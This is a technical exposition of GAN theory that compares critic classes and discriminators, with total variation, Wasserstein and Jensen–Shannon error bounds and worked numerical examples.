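If P and Q need not have smooth densities, they can again differ strongly at high frequencies. Let P put equal mass on 50 evenly spaced points of the circle, and let Q put equal mass on the 50 points halfway between them. All the mass must move π/50, so W1 is 0.063. The best critic with s = 2 has a small hill at each point of P and a small dip at each point of Q, but its limited curvature restricts the height difference between them to π²/(4 · 50²), so d_F is about 0.001. For smooth densities with b = 1, the same value of d_F guaranteed that W1 was at most about 0.01.

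This is the worst that can happen. In the averaging argument, h − f is never larger than w/2, so without any assumption on P and Q the gap it detects is at most w. This gives W1 ≤ d_F/w + w, which is the rescaled bound of the general section with K = 1/w. The best w gives

W1 ≤ 2 √d_F,

and the 50 points attain it exactly. Smoothness in only one of the two distributions does not restore the better exponent: if Q is uniform and P has evenly spaced atoms, W1 is still 1.4 √d_F. For general s, Stéphanovitch and colleagues prove an inequality for any two distributions on a bounded domain that gives W1 an exponent as close to 1/s as we like. A small enough critic's distance still forces W1 to be small, but for s = 5 a distance of 0.001 guarantees only about 0.25, even ignoring constants.

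Training always involves atoms, because P_n consists entirely of them. The better exponent therefore applies only between P and Q̂, and only if the generator cannot copy the sample. Suppose d = 10, s = 6 and n = 10,000, and the generator memorises the data, so that Q̂ = P_n. Its distance from P is then about 0.01 in the critic's metric and about 0.40 in W1. Copying did not worsen the convergence rate in Case 2, where P could be any distribution on the cube. Here it would lose all the benefit of P's smoothness, so the theorem restricts the generator to smooth maps that keep distant points apart.

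Stéphanovitch and colleagues also treat targets that may have atoms, corners or self-intersections, requiring only that g* is smooth. They still obtain the minimax rate, but with a different critic class. For each pair of generators on a fine grid, the class contains the function that best separates them in the chosen metric. This removes the mismatch in smoothness, but each metric needs its own class, and they acknowledge that such a class can't be computed in practice.

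## Case 4: a critic chosen to suit the generator, judged by total variation or Wasserstein distance

In Case 3, a smooth critic could control W1 because both densities were smooth. A limited generator can also let the critic control the metric, even total variation, because the critic only has to separate P from the distributions the generator can produce.

The general bound is not useful for TV. The class H that defines TV contains functions that jump from −1/2 to 1/2, so E(H,F) is at least 1/2 when the critics are continuous. Even the sharper comparison inequality gives at best TV ≤ d_F + TV.

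### The log density ratio as a critic

Suppose P and Q have positive densities p and q on the same domain. Adding the KL divergences in the two directions gives

KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = ∫ log(p/q) · (p − q).

The right-hand side is E_P f − E_Q f for the critic f = log(p/q). If F contains this function, the sum is at most d_F(P, Q). Pinsker's inequality bounds 2 TV² by the KL divergence in either direction, so

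4 TV(P, Q)² ≤ KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) ≤ d_F(P, Q).

If the critic's distance is 0.01, TV is therefore at most 0.05, and F needs only one suitable function for each Q. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of argument to conclude that the generator and critic must be compatible, meaning that the log density ratios must exist and lie in the linear span of F.

The bound improves if F also contains large multiples of the log ratio. For example, let P be the standard normal, let Q be the same distribution shifted by 0.1, and let the critics be ax with a between −1 and 1. The log ratio is −0.1x plus a constant, and d_F is 0.1, so the inequality above gives TV ≤ 0.16. But F also contains ten times the log ratio, up to a constant, so the sum of the KL divergences is at most d_F/10. This lowers the bound on TV to 0.05, compared with a true value of 0.04.

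If F only approximates the log ratio, let α be the sup-norm distance from log(p/q) to the nearest critic. The comparison argument from the general section then gives 4 TV² ≤ d_F + 2α · TV. Solving for TV, we get

TV(P, Q) ≤ (α + √d_F) / 2.

Here the sup-norm error concerns a single function for each Q, where E(H,F) covers every function in H.

### A full error bound in total variation

Liang's later paper combines this argument with an oracle inequality. Training uses n data points and m noise draws, every critic takes values between −B and B, and the optimisation is exact. Up to the constant C, Theorem 6 of that paper bounds the expected value of TV(P, Q̂)² by

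A₁/2 + B √A₂ / (2√2) + C · { √(D_F log n / n) + √((D_F + D_FG) log m / m) }.

| Term | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | sup over Q of inf over f of ‖log(p/q) − f‖∞ | how well the critic can represent the log ratios |
| A₂ | inf over Q of ‖log(p/q)‖∞ | how close the generator can come to P |
| D_F | pseudo-dimension of F | complexity of the critic |
| D_FG | pseudo-dimension of the compositions f(g(z)) | complexity of critic and generator together |

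The paper has 4√2 instead of 2√2, but the larger coefficient is needed when TV is half the L1 distance. We can also replace the A₂ term with B·A₂/4, because TV is at most half of ‖log(p/q)‖∞. If the best available log density is within 0.01 of log p everywhere, this reduces the term from 0.035B to 0.0025B.

The supremum in A₁ runs over the distributions the generator can produce, and the critic may use a different f for each. A₁ also depends on P, so the critic has to suit the target as well as the generator.

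A₁ is infinite if some available Q gives probability zero to a region where P has mass. For such cases Liang uses the squared Hellinger distance, the integral of (√p − √q)². It equals the integral of r(p − q), where

r = (√p − √q) / (√p + √q).

The ratio r lies between −1 and 1. If F contains r, then TV² ≤ d_F. However, r can be very steep. For two parallel line segments at distance θ, r is 1 on one segment and −1 on the other, so a critic that matches it must have slope 2/θ. As the segments approach each other, this slope exceeds any fixed limit.

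### Enlarging the generator can make the critic inadequate

In ordinary density estimation, a richer model has a smaller approximation error and a larger sampling error. A GAN requires choosing two classes, the generator class and the critic class F, and they affect each other. Enlarging F alone reduces A₁ but increases the sampling error. Enlarging the generator class alone reduces A₂ but can increase A₁, because the critic must detect more kinds of failure.

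For example, let P be the standard normal and let the critics be linear. If the generator can only shift a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, every log ratio is linear and the critic is adequate. Now let the generator change the standard deviation too. It can still produce P, but it can also produce a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The linear critic's distance from P to that distribution is 0, although TV is 0.32, so training could settle there. Adding x² to the critic fixes this, but the problem returns if the generator can also produce the fair coin from the start, because the quadratic critic's distance from P to the coin is 0.

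Liang calls the joint choice of the two classes generator-discriminator-pair regularisation. If F consists of all differences log p − log q, where P is a possible target and Q is a distribution the generator can produce, then A₁ = 0. If the generator can also produce every possible target, A₂ = 0 and only the sampling terms remain. Making either class larger than this raises the bound without reducing any approximation error. This compares only upper bounds, so a larger pair could still have a smaller actual error. Liang conjectures that tuning the two networks together helps explain the practical success of GANs.

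Optimal transport pairs the generator and critic in a similar way. For the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the noise distribution and P, the best dual function f gives a generator that reproduces P, g(z) = z − ∇f(z). Under conditions on the domains, if both densities have smoothness s, then the critic f has smoothness s + 2 and the generator g has smoothness s + 1.

### Leaky-ReLU and Gaussian generators

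Liang works out the matching critic for a deep generator. The noise is uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube, and the generator has L layers with invertible d × d weight matrices. Its activation is the leaky ReLU max(t, at) with 0 < a < 1, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

Each negative input to a neuron multiplies volume by a. So, within the region the generator fills, log p(x) is a constant plus log(1/a) times the number of neurons that had negative inputs when the generator produced x. For example, with d = 1, a = 1/2 and a single neuron whose slope changes at the middle of the noise interval, the output, scaled to [0,1], has density 1.5 on the first third of its range and 0.75 on the rest.

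A critic can compute this count by running the generator's layers backwards and applying a threshold to each recovered input. The difference between two such networks is log(p/q). If P comes from the same family of generators, Theorem 10 bounds the expected TV² by a constant times

√( d² L² log(dL) · max(log n / n, log m / m) ).

The theorem also requires all the generators to fill the same region. With L = 1 and d = 1, for example, the generators produce uniform distributions on intervals. Each log density is constant on its interval, so the matching critic is constant too and cannot separate [0,1] from [1,2]. Gradient descent also could not train this critic directly, because the gradient of a threshold is zero almost everywhere.

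The bound depends only polynomially on the dimension, but it falls slowly with n because it bounds TV². Ignoring the constant, with d = 10, L = 3 and m = n, the bound on TV is 0.45 with a million data points and 0.15 with a hundred million.

For a d-dimensional normal target, a linear generator and a critic with one hidden layer of squared activations are enough. With p-dimensional normal noise, where p is at least d, Liang's Corollary 11 bounds the expected TV² by a constant times

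√( d² log d / n + (pd + d²) log(p + d) / m ).

A non-constant quadratic is unbounded on the whole space, so the critics satisfy the limit B in Theorem 6 only with some further treatment of the tails. Up to a logarithm, the number of samples grows like d², which is the best possible dependence on dimension. The dependence on accuracy is worse than necessary: for a TV error of 0.1 in ten dimensions, this bound requires about a million samples, while the sample mean and covariance need about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

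The bound requires extra samples because of how it is proved, not because of the critic. When Q is close to P, a class of quadratics with bounded coefficients contains large multiples of the log ratio. d_F is then of the same order as √KL, by the exponential-family result of Bai and colleagues in the opening section. The sampling error in d_F is about d/√n, so the TV error is also about d/√n, as with the classical estimates.

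### Critics that match W1 on the generator's family

Bai and colleagues ask for a comparison in both directions. A critic class has restricted approximability if, for every Q the generator can produce,

γ_L(W1(P, Q)) ≲ d_F(P, Q) ≲ γ_U(W1(P, Q)),

where γ_L and γ_U are increasing functions that are zero at zero, and ≲ hides constants. The lower bound means that a generator with a small critic's distance cannot have lost much of P. The upper bound means that a large critic's distance reveals a real failure in W1. They mostly assume that P itself belongs to the generator's family, and prove the following comparisons:

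| Generator | Critic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| normals in d dimensions, with limits on mean and covariance | one ReLU neuron with weights of norm at most 1 | W1/√d ≲ d_F ≤ W1 |
| exponential family on a bounded domain | linear in the family's statistics | W1 ≲ d_F ≲ W1 |
| mixtures of k normals with identity covariance and means of length at most D | difference of two log mixture densities | W1²/(D² + 1) ≤ d_F ≤ 2D · W1 |
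| invertible networks | difference of two log densities | W1² ≲ d_F ≲ W1, plus a tiny term |

The factor √d in the first row is a real loss. Let P be the standard normal in 100 dimensions and Q the same distribution stretched by 10% in every direction. W1 is 1.0, because every point moves outwards by a tenth of its distance from the origin. But d_F is only 0.04, because a single neuron depends on only one direction, and the two distributions differ very little in any one direction.

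The squares in the last two rows come from the log-ratio argument followed by a transport inequality due to Bobkov and Götze. If every 1-Lipschitz function of a draw from P has tails no heavier than those of a normal with variance v, then W1² ≤ 2v · KL(Q‖P). A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small W1, but the bound on W1 shrinks only as the square root of the KL divergence.

These critics also have small sampling errors. For mixtures, the error in d_F is of order √(kd log n / n) for fixed D, up to factors that depend on k and the smallest mixture weight. The W1 error is then of order n^(−1/4) up to logarithms, compared with n^(−1/d) in Case 2, where P could be any distribution on the cube. The exponent −1/4 does not depend on the dimension, though the constants grow polynomially in d.

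### Invertible generators and bounded weights

The invertible generators have ℓ layers with square weight matrices. The matrices and their inverses have operator norm at most R, so no matrix stretches or compresses any direction by more than a factor of R. The activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, and the noise is normal with standard deviation between δ and 1 in each coordinate. The proof has four steps.

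1. The inverse of the generator is also a network. By the change-of-variables formula, log p(x) is a quadratic function of the recovered noise, plus terms for the slopes of the activations, plus a constant from the determinants of the weight matrices. A network with at most ℓ + 1 layers and of order ℓd² parameters can compute it.
2. Let F contain every difference between two such networks. It then contains every log ratio, so d_F bounds the sum of the KL divergences.
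3. The generator has Lipschitz constant at most R^ℓ and its noise is normal, so the transport inequality applies in both directions. Adding them gives W1 ≤ R^ℓ √d_F.
4. The critics are not Lipschitz on the whole space, because they contain a quadratic term. They are Lipschitz on a large ball that holds almost all the mass, which gives the upper bound and its small extra term.

The limit on the weights matters more as the network gets deeper. With R = 2 and a critic's distance of 0.01, the upper bound on W1 is 0.4 for two layers and 102 for ten. Liang's theorem for leaky-ReLU networks requires only invertible matrices and states the dependence on depth explicitly, but its extra assumption about a common region is restrictive. Some restriction is unavoidable because of the pseudorandom generators in Case 1.

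Invertibility also requires the noise to have as many dimensions as the data. We can imitate low-dimensional data by making some noise coordinates small, but the sampling error is then of order √(d⁴ log n / (δ⁴ n)). Ignoring constants, for d = 10 and a million data points, this is 0.37 with δ = 1 and 37 with δ = 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.37 with δ = 0.1 would take about 17 billion points.

If the noise really has fewer dimensions than the data, the KL divergence is usually infinite and the argument fails. Bai and colleagues handle one-to-one generators of this kind by adding normal noise of standard deviation β to both P and Q. They then minimise

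( d_F(P^β, Q^β) + β log(1/β) )^(1/2)

over β as well as Q, where P^β and Q^β are the noisy distributions. The critic approximates the log density of a noisy distribution by finding the generator input that best explains x and integrating over nearby inputs. Up to constants, W1 is at most this new distance, which settles the question of diversity.

The reverse comparison is weak because the critics can have slopes of order β⁻⁴. The theorem bounds the new distance by a multiple of W1^(1/6) plus a tiny term, but balancing the two terms in its proof gives only W1^(1/10), up to a logarithm. A large value of the new distance is therefore poor evidence that W1 is large.

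### Experiments with matched and ordinary critics

Bai and colleagues tested whether the comparison holds for trained networks. Their targets were points on a circle and on a spiral in two dimensions. The generator and critic were ordinary ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the critic took ten steps for each generator step. They measured d_F by training a critic from scratch on fresh samples, and computed W1 directly between samples. Both distances were large after 500 iterations. By 10,000 iterations the generator was close to the target. The two distances tracked each other closely during training.

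A second experiment used invertible two-layer generators in ten dimensions, with a random network of the same kind as the target. The KL divergence can be computed for these generators. With the matched critic and six random starting points, it began at around 10 to 30 and fell below 1 in the best run. A gradient penalty gave better results than clamping the weights, and the distance measured by a newly trained critic showed the same improvement. The usual training loss tracked the improvement less well, because the critic that produces it has not reached its optimum.

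To remove the effect of generator training, they also compared pairs of generators that differed by small random changes in their weights. For each pair, they trained a critic from five starting points and kept the largest value of d_F. The correlation between log d_F and the log of the summed KL divergences was 0.73 for the matched critic and 0.75 for an ordinary fully connected one. The matched architecture was therefore unnecessary for this purpose, probably because an ordinary network can approximate the same log ratios. With either critic, log d_F explained only a little over half of the variation in log KL.

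Bai and colleagues conjecture that poor diversity in practice comes from imperfect optimisation rather than a weak critic class. The StackedMNIST result in Case 1 also suggests this. Bai and colleagues' experiments are limited evidence for images, because they used only two and ten dimensions and, in the invertible case, the generator could reproduce the target exactly. They also cite a study in which GAN training on real images made the KL divergence very large, and infer that an invertible network cannot generate such data.

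### The Yatracos class: an exact match for a finite family

For a finite family of densities, a few sets reproduce TV exactly. TV between P_i and P_j is the difference in the probability they give to the set {p_i > p_j}, where log(p_i/p_j) is positive. Yatracos proposed in 1985 to collect these sets for all pairs in the family. A critic that is 1 on one of the sets and 0 elsewhere then gives

max over A of |P_i(A) − P_j(A)| = TV(P_i, P_j)

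for every pair of members. No set can give more than TV, and the pair's own set attains it. This critic uses only the sign of the log ratio, so it avoids the square root in Pinsker's inequality.

Take three densities on [0,1]. Let p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 2x, and let p₃ be 1.5 on the middle half and 0.5 elsewhere. One set per pair is enough, because the complement of a set gives the same difference in probability:

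| Set | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₂ > p₁: above 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| p₃ > p₁: between 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| p₃ > p₂: below 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.875 |

The largest difference between the P₁ and P₂ columns is 0.25, which is their TV distance. For P₁ and P₃ it is also 0.25, and for P₂ and P₃ it is 0.3125. The three critics therefore give the same distances for these pairs as the set of all functions with values between −1/2 and 1/2.

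The minimum-distance estimator selects the member whose probabilities on these sets are closest to the sample's. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) traces this estimator to Yatracos. In our terms, it is a GAN with a finite generator. Suppose the three sets contain 72%, 52% and 60% of the data. The largest discrepancy is 0.22 for P₁, 0.04 for P₂ and 0.275 for P₃, so the estimator selects P₂.

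If the target P is outside the family, the sets still give the exact TV between members, but they may underestimate the distance from P to a member. Let P have density 0.8 in the two outer quarters of [0,1] and 1.5 in the middle half, except for a gap from 0.45 to 0.55 where its density is 0. It gives the three sets probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8:

| Member | Distance from P on the three sets | TV from P |
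|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| P₃ | 0.15 | 0.15 |

P₂ is further away on both measures. The estimator selects P₁ even with unlimited data, although P₃ is closer to P in TV. None of the three sets isolates the gap, which accounts for half of P₁'s distance from P.

The possible loss has a limit. Let P_j be the member closest to P in TV, let P̂ be the selected member, and let Δ be the largest error in the sample's probabilities on the sets. Write d_A for the largest difference in probability over the sets. Then

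TV(P, P̂) ≤ TV(P, P_j) + d_A(P_j, P̂) ≤ TV(P, P_j) + 2 d_A(P_j, P_n) ≤ 3 TV(P, P_j) + 2Δ.

The first step uses the exact match between members, and the second holds because P̂ is at least as close to the sample as P_j is. If a fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary source, the resulting distribution is within ε of the uncontaminated member, so the first term is at most 3ε. *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) replaces the infinite family of normal mixtures with a finite one that comes close to every member, then uses this robustness to estimate normal mixtures from contaminated data.

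The sampling error is small because there are few sets. With three sets and 10,000 data points, Hoeffding's inequality gives Δ < 0.016 with probability at least 95%, whereas the TV between the sample and any density is 1. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness* (2021) notes that selecting a good candidate takes far fewer samples than accurately estimating even one candidate's distance from P. The sampling error grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Computation grows faster, as the cube of the number of candidates, though *Density estimation in linear time* (2007) reduces this to the square with the same guarantee.

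An infinite family can also have a manageable class of sets. For one-dimensional normals, each set is where a quadratic is positive, which is an interval, a half-line or the outside of an interval. Log-concave densities, whose logarithms are concave, are harder. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (2026) explains that their sets have unbounded VC dimension, meaning they can pick out every subset of some arbitrarily large collections of points. Statisticians avoid this by using the sets for piecewise linear densities, which approximate log-concave densities well. The target is then slightly outside the family, and the factor 3 multiplies that approximation error.

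## Case 5: the original log-loss GAN with a limited discriminator

The earlier cases scored the critic by a difference of averages. The original GAN uses a log loss instead, and its critic, the discriminator D, gives each point a number between 0 and 1. With an unlimited discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between P and Q. A limited discriminator gives only a lower bound on that divergence, and the bound can be zero even when the divergence is at its maximum.

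Suppose a fair coin decides whether we draw x from P or from Q, and D(x) estimates the probability that x came from P. The discriminator maximises

½ E_P log D + ½ E_Q log(1 − D),

which is the average log-probability it gives to the right answer. (The 2014 paper leaves out the halves.) A point where the densities are p and q contributes ½(p log D + q log(1 − D)), which is largest at D* = p/(p + q). Substituting D* and adding log 2 gives

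JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M = (P + Q)/2 is the equal mixture of the two distributions. The divergence is 0 only when P = Q, and reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.693, when P and Q do not overlap.

### The shortfall of a limited discriminator

Let F now be the set of available discriminators, and let J_F(P, Q) be log 2 plus the best score in F. If m is the density of M, then p = 2mD* and q = 2m(1 − D*). Subtracting the score of D from the score of D* gives

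J_F(P, Q) = JS(P, Q) − min over D in F of E_M kl(D*(x)‖D(x)),

where kl(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between coins with probabilities a and b of heads. The shortfall is therefore the average KL divergence between the optimal outputs and those of the best available discriminator. It is never negative, so the generator is minimising a lower bound, and a small value of J_F does not imply a small JS divergence.

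The normal distribution and the fair coin from the opening section are an extreme case. In practice D is the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) of a network's output u. Here u can be any quadratic in x, with coefficients of any size. The score is concave in the coefficients, and its gradient at u = 0 is proportional to the differences between the two distributions' first two moments, which are zero. The best discriminator therefore outputs 1/2 everywhere, and J_F is 0 even though the JS divergence is 0.693.

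### A second-order error in the discriminator

When the discriminator is close to D*, the shortfall is much smaller than the error in its outputs. If the optimal output is 0.5 and the discriminator gives 0.6, then

kl(0.5‖0.6) = ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

An output of 0.55 reduces this to 0.0050, so halving the error divides the shortfall by four. In the general bound for IPMs, halving the sup-norm error from 0.1 to 0.05 only halves the added term, from 0.2 to 0.1. The log loss has zero slope at its maximum, D*, so small errors matter only through the curvature. An IPM's objective is linear in the critic and has no such flat maximum.

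For any two outputs a and b,

2(a − b)² ≤ kl(a‖b) ≤ (a − b)² / (b(1 − b)).

If the discriminator's outputs lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and are within α of D* everywhere, the shortfall is at most about 11α². *Rates of convergence for density estimation with generative adversarial networks* (Belomestny, Moulines and colleagues, 2021) proves upper and lower bounds of this kind using the average squared error, so a large error in a region with little probability mass adds little to the shortfall.

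The condition on the outputs matters because, without it, the shortfall can be about as large as the error itself. For example, where Q has no mass, D* is 1 and an output of b gives a shortfall of −log b. For b = 0.9, the error is 0.1 and the shortfall is 0.105. We can avoid the condition by measuring the error in u instead of D. The optimal u is log(p/q), the log density ratio of Case 4, and the logistic function is flat enough that an error of at most α in u gives a shortfall of at most α²/8. But this bound requires a finite log ratio, so it doesn't apply where only one distribution has mass.

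The smaller error term is partly a matter of scale, because the JS divergence itself behaves like a squared distance. Let P put probability 0.6 on the point 0 and 0.4 on the point 1, and let Q have these probabilities reversed. The optimal outputs are 0.6 and 0.4. A discriminator that can only output 1/2 is wrong by 0.1 at both points and gives J_F = 0. The JS divergence is 0.0201, which looks negligible, but TV is 0.2. In general, Pinsker's inequality gives

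TV(P, Q) ≤ √(2 JS(P, Q)),

so converting the guarantee to TV takes the square root of the shortfall and makes the error first-order again.

### Convergence rates in Jensen–Shannon divergence

The second-order error does help when the JS divergence is the evaluation measure. Belomestny and colleagues let Δ_G be the smallest JS divergence the generator can achieve, and Δ_D the largest shortfall over all the distributions it can produce. Let k be the total number of parameters in both networks, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With high probability, and up to constants, the trained generator satisfies

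JS(P, Q̂) − Δ_G − Δ_D ≲ √((Δ_G + Δ_D) k/n) + k/n.

An earlier bound had √(k/n) on the right-hand side, apart from logarithms. With k = 100 and n = 10,000, that is 0.1, while k/n is 0.01. The improvement is possible because the loss becomes less noisy as Q approaches P. The best discriminator is then close to 1/2 everywhere, so log D hardly varies from one data point to the next, whereas an IPM's best critic does not become nearly constant.

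To obtain a rate, Belomestny and colleagues assume that P is the distribution of g*(U), where U is uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube and g* is a smooth invertible map of the cube to itself. P then has a density of some smoothness β, assumed to be above 2, that stays between two positive constants. The networks use squared ReLU activations so that the generator's density is smooth too. With high probability, the JS divergence is at most of order

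(log n / n)^(2β/(2β+d)),

and no estimator can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor. For β = 3, d = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 0.03. The earlier oracle inequality would give 0.08. An error of 0.03 in JS still allows a TV of 0.25.

A network with N parameters can approximate D* with an error of about N^(−β/d). The shortfall is second-order in this error, so it is about N^(−2β/d). Setting this equal to the sampling error N/n gives N = n^(d/(2β+d)) and the rate above. If the shortfall were first-order, the same calculation would give only n^(−β/(β+d)), or 0.12 in the example.

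These results require as many noise dimensions as data dimensions. With fewer noise dimensions, the JS divergence between the generator's distribution and any P with a density is usually log 2, for the same reason that the TV distance is 1.

### The exact objective under a restriction

The shortfall formula tells us how much a restriction loses, but not which distributions training then prefers. Farnia and Tse (2018), in *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs*, answer this for convex classes by introducing an intermediate distribution R. Suppose the domain is closed and bounded, the functions log D form a convex set, and multiplying D by a constant keeps it in the class as long as its outputs stay below 1. Then

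J_F(P, Q) = min over R of { JS(R, Q) + ½ max over D in F of (E_P log D − E_R log D) }.

The generator only has to be close to some R that resembles P on the discriminator's features. The second term penalises differences between P and R in the averages of those features. If the class is instead a linear space, any difference can be magnified without limit, so the penalty becomes a constraint that R match P exactly in all these averages. The proof writes the right-hand side as a minimum over R of a maximum over D and swaps the two. A minimax theorem allows the swap because the expression is convex in R and linear in log D.

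Network classes are not usually convex, so Farnia and Tse consider averages of several networks. They show that averaging on the order of k log(1/ε)/ε² networks is enough to come within ε of any function in the convex hull, where k is now the dimension of the data.

When u is a weighted sum of fixed features, including a constant, with no limit on the weights, fitting D is logistic regression. By the standard dual of that problem, J_F(P, Q) is also exactly the smallest JS divergence between any P′ and Q′ that have the same mixture as P and Q and for which P′ has the same feature averages as P. In the example of the normal and the coin, P′ and Q′ can both equal M, so J_F is zero.

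Liu and Chaudhuri (2018), in *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs*, prove a similar duality for general f-divergences and any convex penalty on the discriminator that ignores added constants. For the KL divergence and a discriminator linear in features φ, with weights of Euclidean length at most κ, the objective is

min over R of { KL(R‖Q) + κ ‖E_P φ − E_R φ‖ }.

The GAN combines the method of moments with maximum likelihood, which minimises KL(P_n‖Q). Liu and Chaudhuri point out that when the generator cannot produce P, the GAN's solution generally differs from both the method-of-moments solution and the maximum-likelihood solution.

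Combining the log loss with a limited discriminator can be worse than either alone. Suppose P is the standard normal, φ(x) = x, and the generator can produce only two normal distributions: A, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and B, with mean 2 and standard deviation 4.

| Objective | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference in means | 1 | 2 | A |
| KL(P‖Q), as in maximum likelihood | 0.50 | 1.04 | A |
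| linear KL-GAN, κ = 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.12 | A |
| linear KL-GAN, no limit on κ | 0.50 | 0.125 | B |

Without a limit on the weights, R must have mean 0. B is so spread out that shifting its mean to 0 requires little KL divergence, although its mean is further from 0 than A's and its standard deviation is wrong. A tight limit makes the moment penalty dominate, so the GAN behaves like the method of moments.

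### Lipschitz discriminators when P and Q barely overlap

So far the restriction has only removed information. When P and Q barely overlap, it can make training possible. Return to the two parallel line segments at distance θ from the opening section. As with TV, an unlimited discriminator gives the generator no gradient here. Now require u to have slope at most L. The best u is Lθ/2 on one segment and −Lθ/2 on the other, and

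J_L = log 2 − log(1 + e^(−Lθ/2)),

where J_L is the value of J_F for this class.

| Distance θ (equal to W1) | Unlimited discriminator | L = 100 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.219 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.686 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.219 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With L = 1 the objective falls steadily as the segments approach each other. With L = 100 it is still continuous, but at θ = 1 its gradient is about 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to train with. A limit on steepness therefore has to suit the distance between P and Q.

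Farnia and Tse relate the Lipschitz-limited GAN to a hybrid divergence,

min over R of { W1(Q, R) + JS(R, P) }.

In the hybrid of W1 and the JS divergence, some of the mass can move a short distance, which W1 penalises, and the JS divergence measures only the remaining difference. The hybrid provably changes continuously with the generator's parameters if the generator itself does.

In experiments on bedroom photographs, DCGANs were trained for 200,000 generator steps, and the objective was estimated from 2,000 validation images. With only batch normalisation, the estimated JS divergence stayed near its maximum and was a poor guide to image quality. From about step 110,000, the generator collapsed to producing only a few kinds of image. With spectral normalisation, which limits the discriminator's steepness by rescaling its weight matrices, the estimate fell steadily and the images looked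 better. Changing the normalisation also affects optimisation in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the divergence.

### The Wasserstein guarantee and its rate

Kunkel and Trabs (2024), in *A Wasserstein perspective of Vanilla GANs*, show that the log loss with Lipschitz discriminators controls W1. On the unit cube with L above 2, they bound the objective from above by a multiple of W1, and from below by a multiple of W1 or W1², whichever bound is smaller. A short argument gives explicit constants. The inequality log(2σ(u)) ≥ u/2 − u²/8 implies

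J_L ≥ ¼(E_P u − E_Q u) − ⅛ E_M u².

Let u be a multiple of the 1-Lipschitz function that attains W1, shifted to be centred on zero, and choose the best multiple. If the domain has diameter Δ, this gives the lower bound in

min{ L·W1/8, W1²/(2Δ²) } ≤ J_L ≤ L·W1/4.

The upper bound follows from pairing each point of P with the point of Q to which its mass moves.

The square in the lower bound is unavoidable. In the two-point example W1 is 0.2, so the lower bound with L = 1 is 0.0200, and the actual value is 0.0201. Steeper discriminators cannot raise this value, because it is already the full JS divergence. Kunkel and Trabs give another example with two pairs of points and a discriminator whose u is linear, where the objective is again of order W1² for small shifts.

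The square also slows the convergence rate they can prove. Suppose the generator can produce P exactly. The trained Q̂ has an objective no larger than that of P, so J_L(P_n, Q̂) ≤ L·W1(P_n, P)/4. Converting this back to W1 takes a square root. If the noise has d* > 2 dimensions and P is the image of the noise under a Lipschitz map, W1(P, P_n) is of order n^(−1/d*), and the final error is at most of order

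n^(−1/(2d*)),

compared with n^(−1/d*) for a Wasserstein GAN. For d* = 4 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, these are 0.32 and 0.10. The log-loss bound needs 100 million data points to reach 0.10. Unlike the JS results, it does not require a density and does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space.

The slower rate is only an upper bound. If the generator can copy the sample, as in Case 2, exact training brings J_L(P_n, Q̂) to zero, so W1(P_n, Q̂) is zero too. The error is then W1(P, P_n), and the square root adds nothing to it. In their numerical example, Kunkel and Trabs generate points on a curve in three dimensions from one-dimensional noise. The error, measured by averaging W1 over the three coordinates, fell roughly as n^(−1/2) between 10 and 1,000 data points, faster than the n^(−1/4) their theorem guarantees. Clipping the discriminator's weights made the results less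 variable over 50 runs, although some unclipped runs did just as well.

ReLU networks with a strict slope limit have the difficulty described in Case 2. Kunkel and Trabs therefore relax the limit to Hölder smoothness α below 1, which permits somewhat steeper changes over short distances. This gives a rate of n^(−α/(2d*)). We can choose α as close to 1 as we like, but the number of discriminator weights the theorem requires grows as a power of n, and that power gets ever higher as α approaches 1.

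### First-order errors for restricted f-divergences

A network discriminator only approximates the class of Lipschitz discriminators, and the error from this second approximation is not squared, unlike the earlier one. For the two segments at θ = 0.1, the best u with slope at most 1 is ±0.05. If the network can only reach slope 0.5, its best u is ±0.025, and the objective falls from 0.0247 to 0.0124. This drop is about half the sup-norm error of 0.025. The best Lipschitz discriminator is at the edge of its class, where the log-loss objective is still rising, so a small error lowers the objective roughly in proportion to its size. In Kunkel and Trabs's bound on W1, the discriminator term is the square root of the sup-norm error when that error is below 1.

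Birrell proves a first-order bound for general f-divergences. Let H be the intended class of critics and F a smaller class inside it, and suppose all critics take values in an interval of length r. Restricting the critics to F lowers the objective by at most

c(r) · E(H,F),

where c(r) depends on the divergence. For KL, c(r) = 1 + e^r. For twice the JS divergence, with log(2D) as the critic up to a constant,

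c(r) = 1 + e^r / (2 − e^r).

At r = 0.5 these constants are 2.6 and 5.7, compared with 2 for an IPM. Both approach 2 as r shrinks, because the loss is then nearly linear over the critics' range. The JS constant becomes infinite at r = log 2, so this bound applies only to critics with a narrow range. The bound is also loose when F is close to the unrestricted optimum, where the true loss is of second order.

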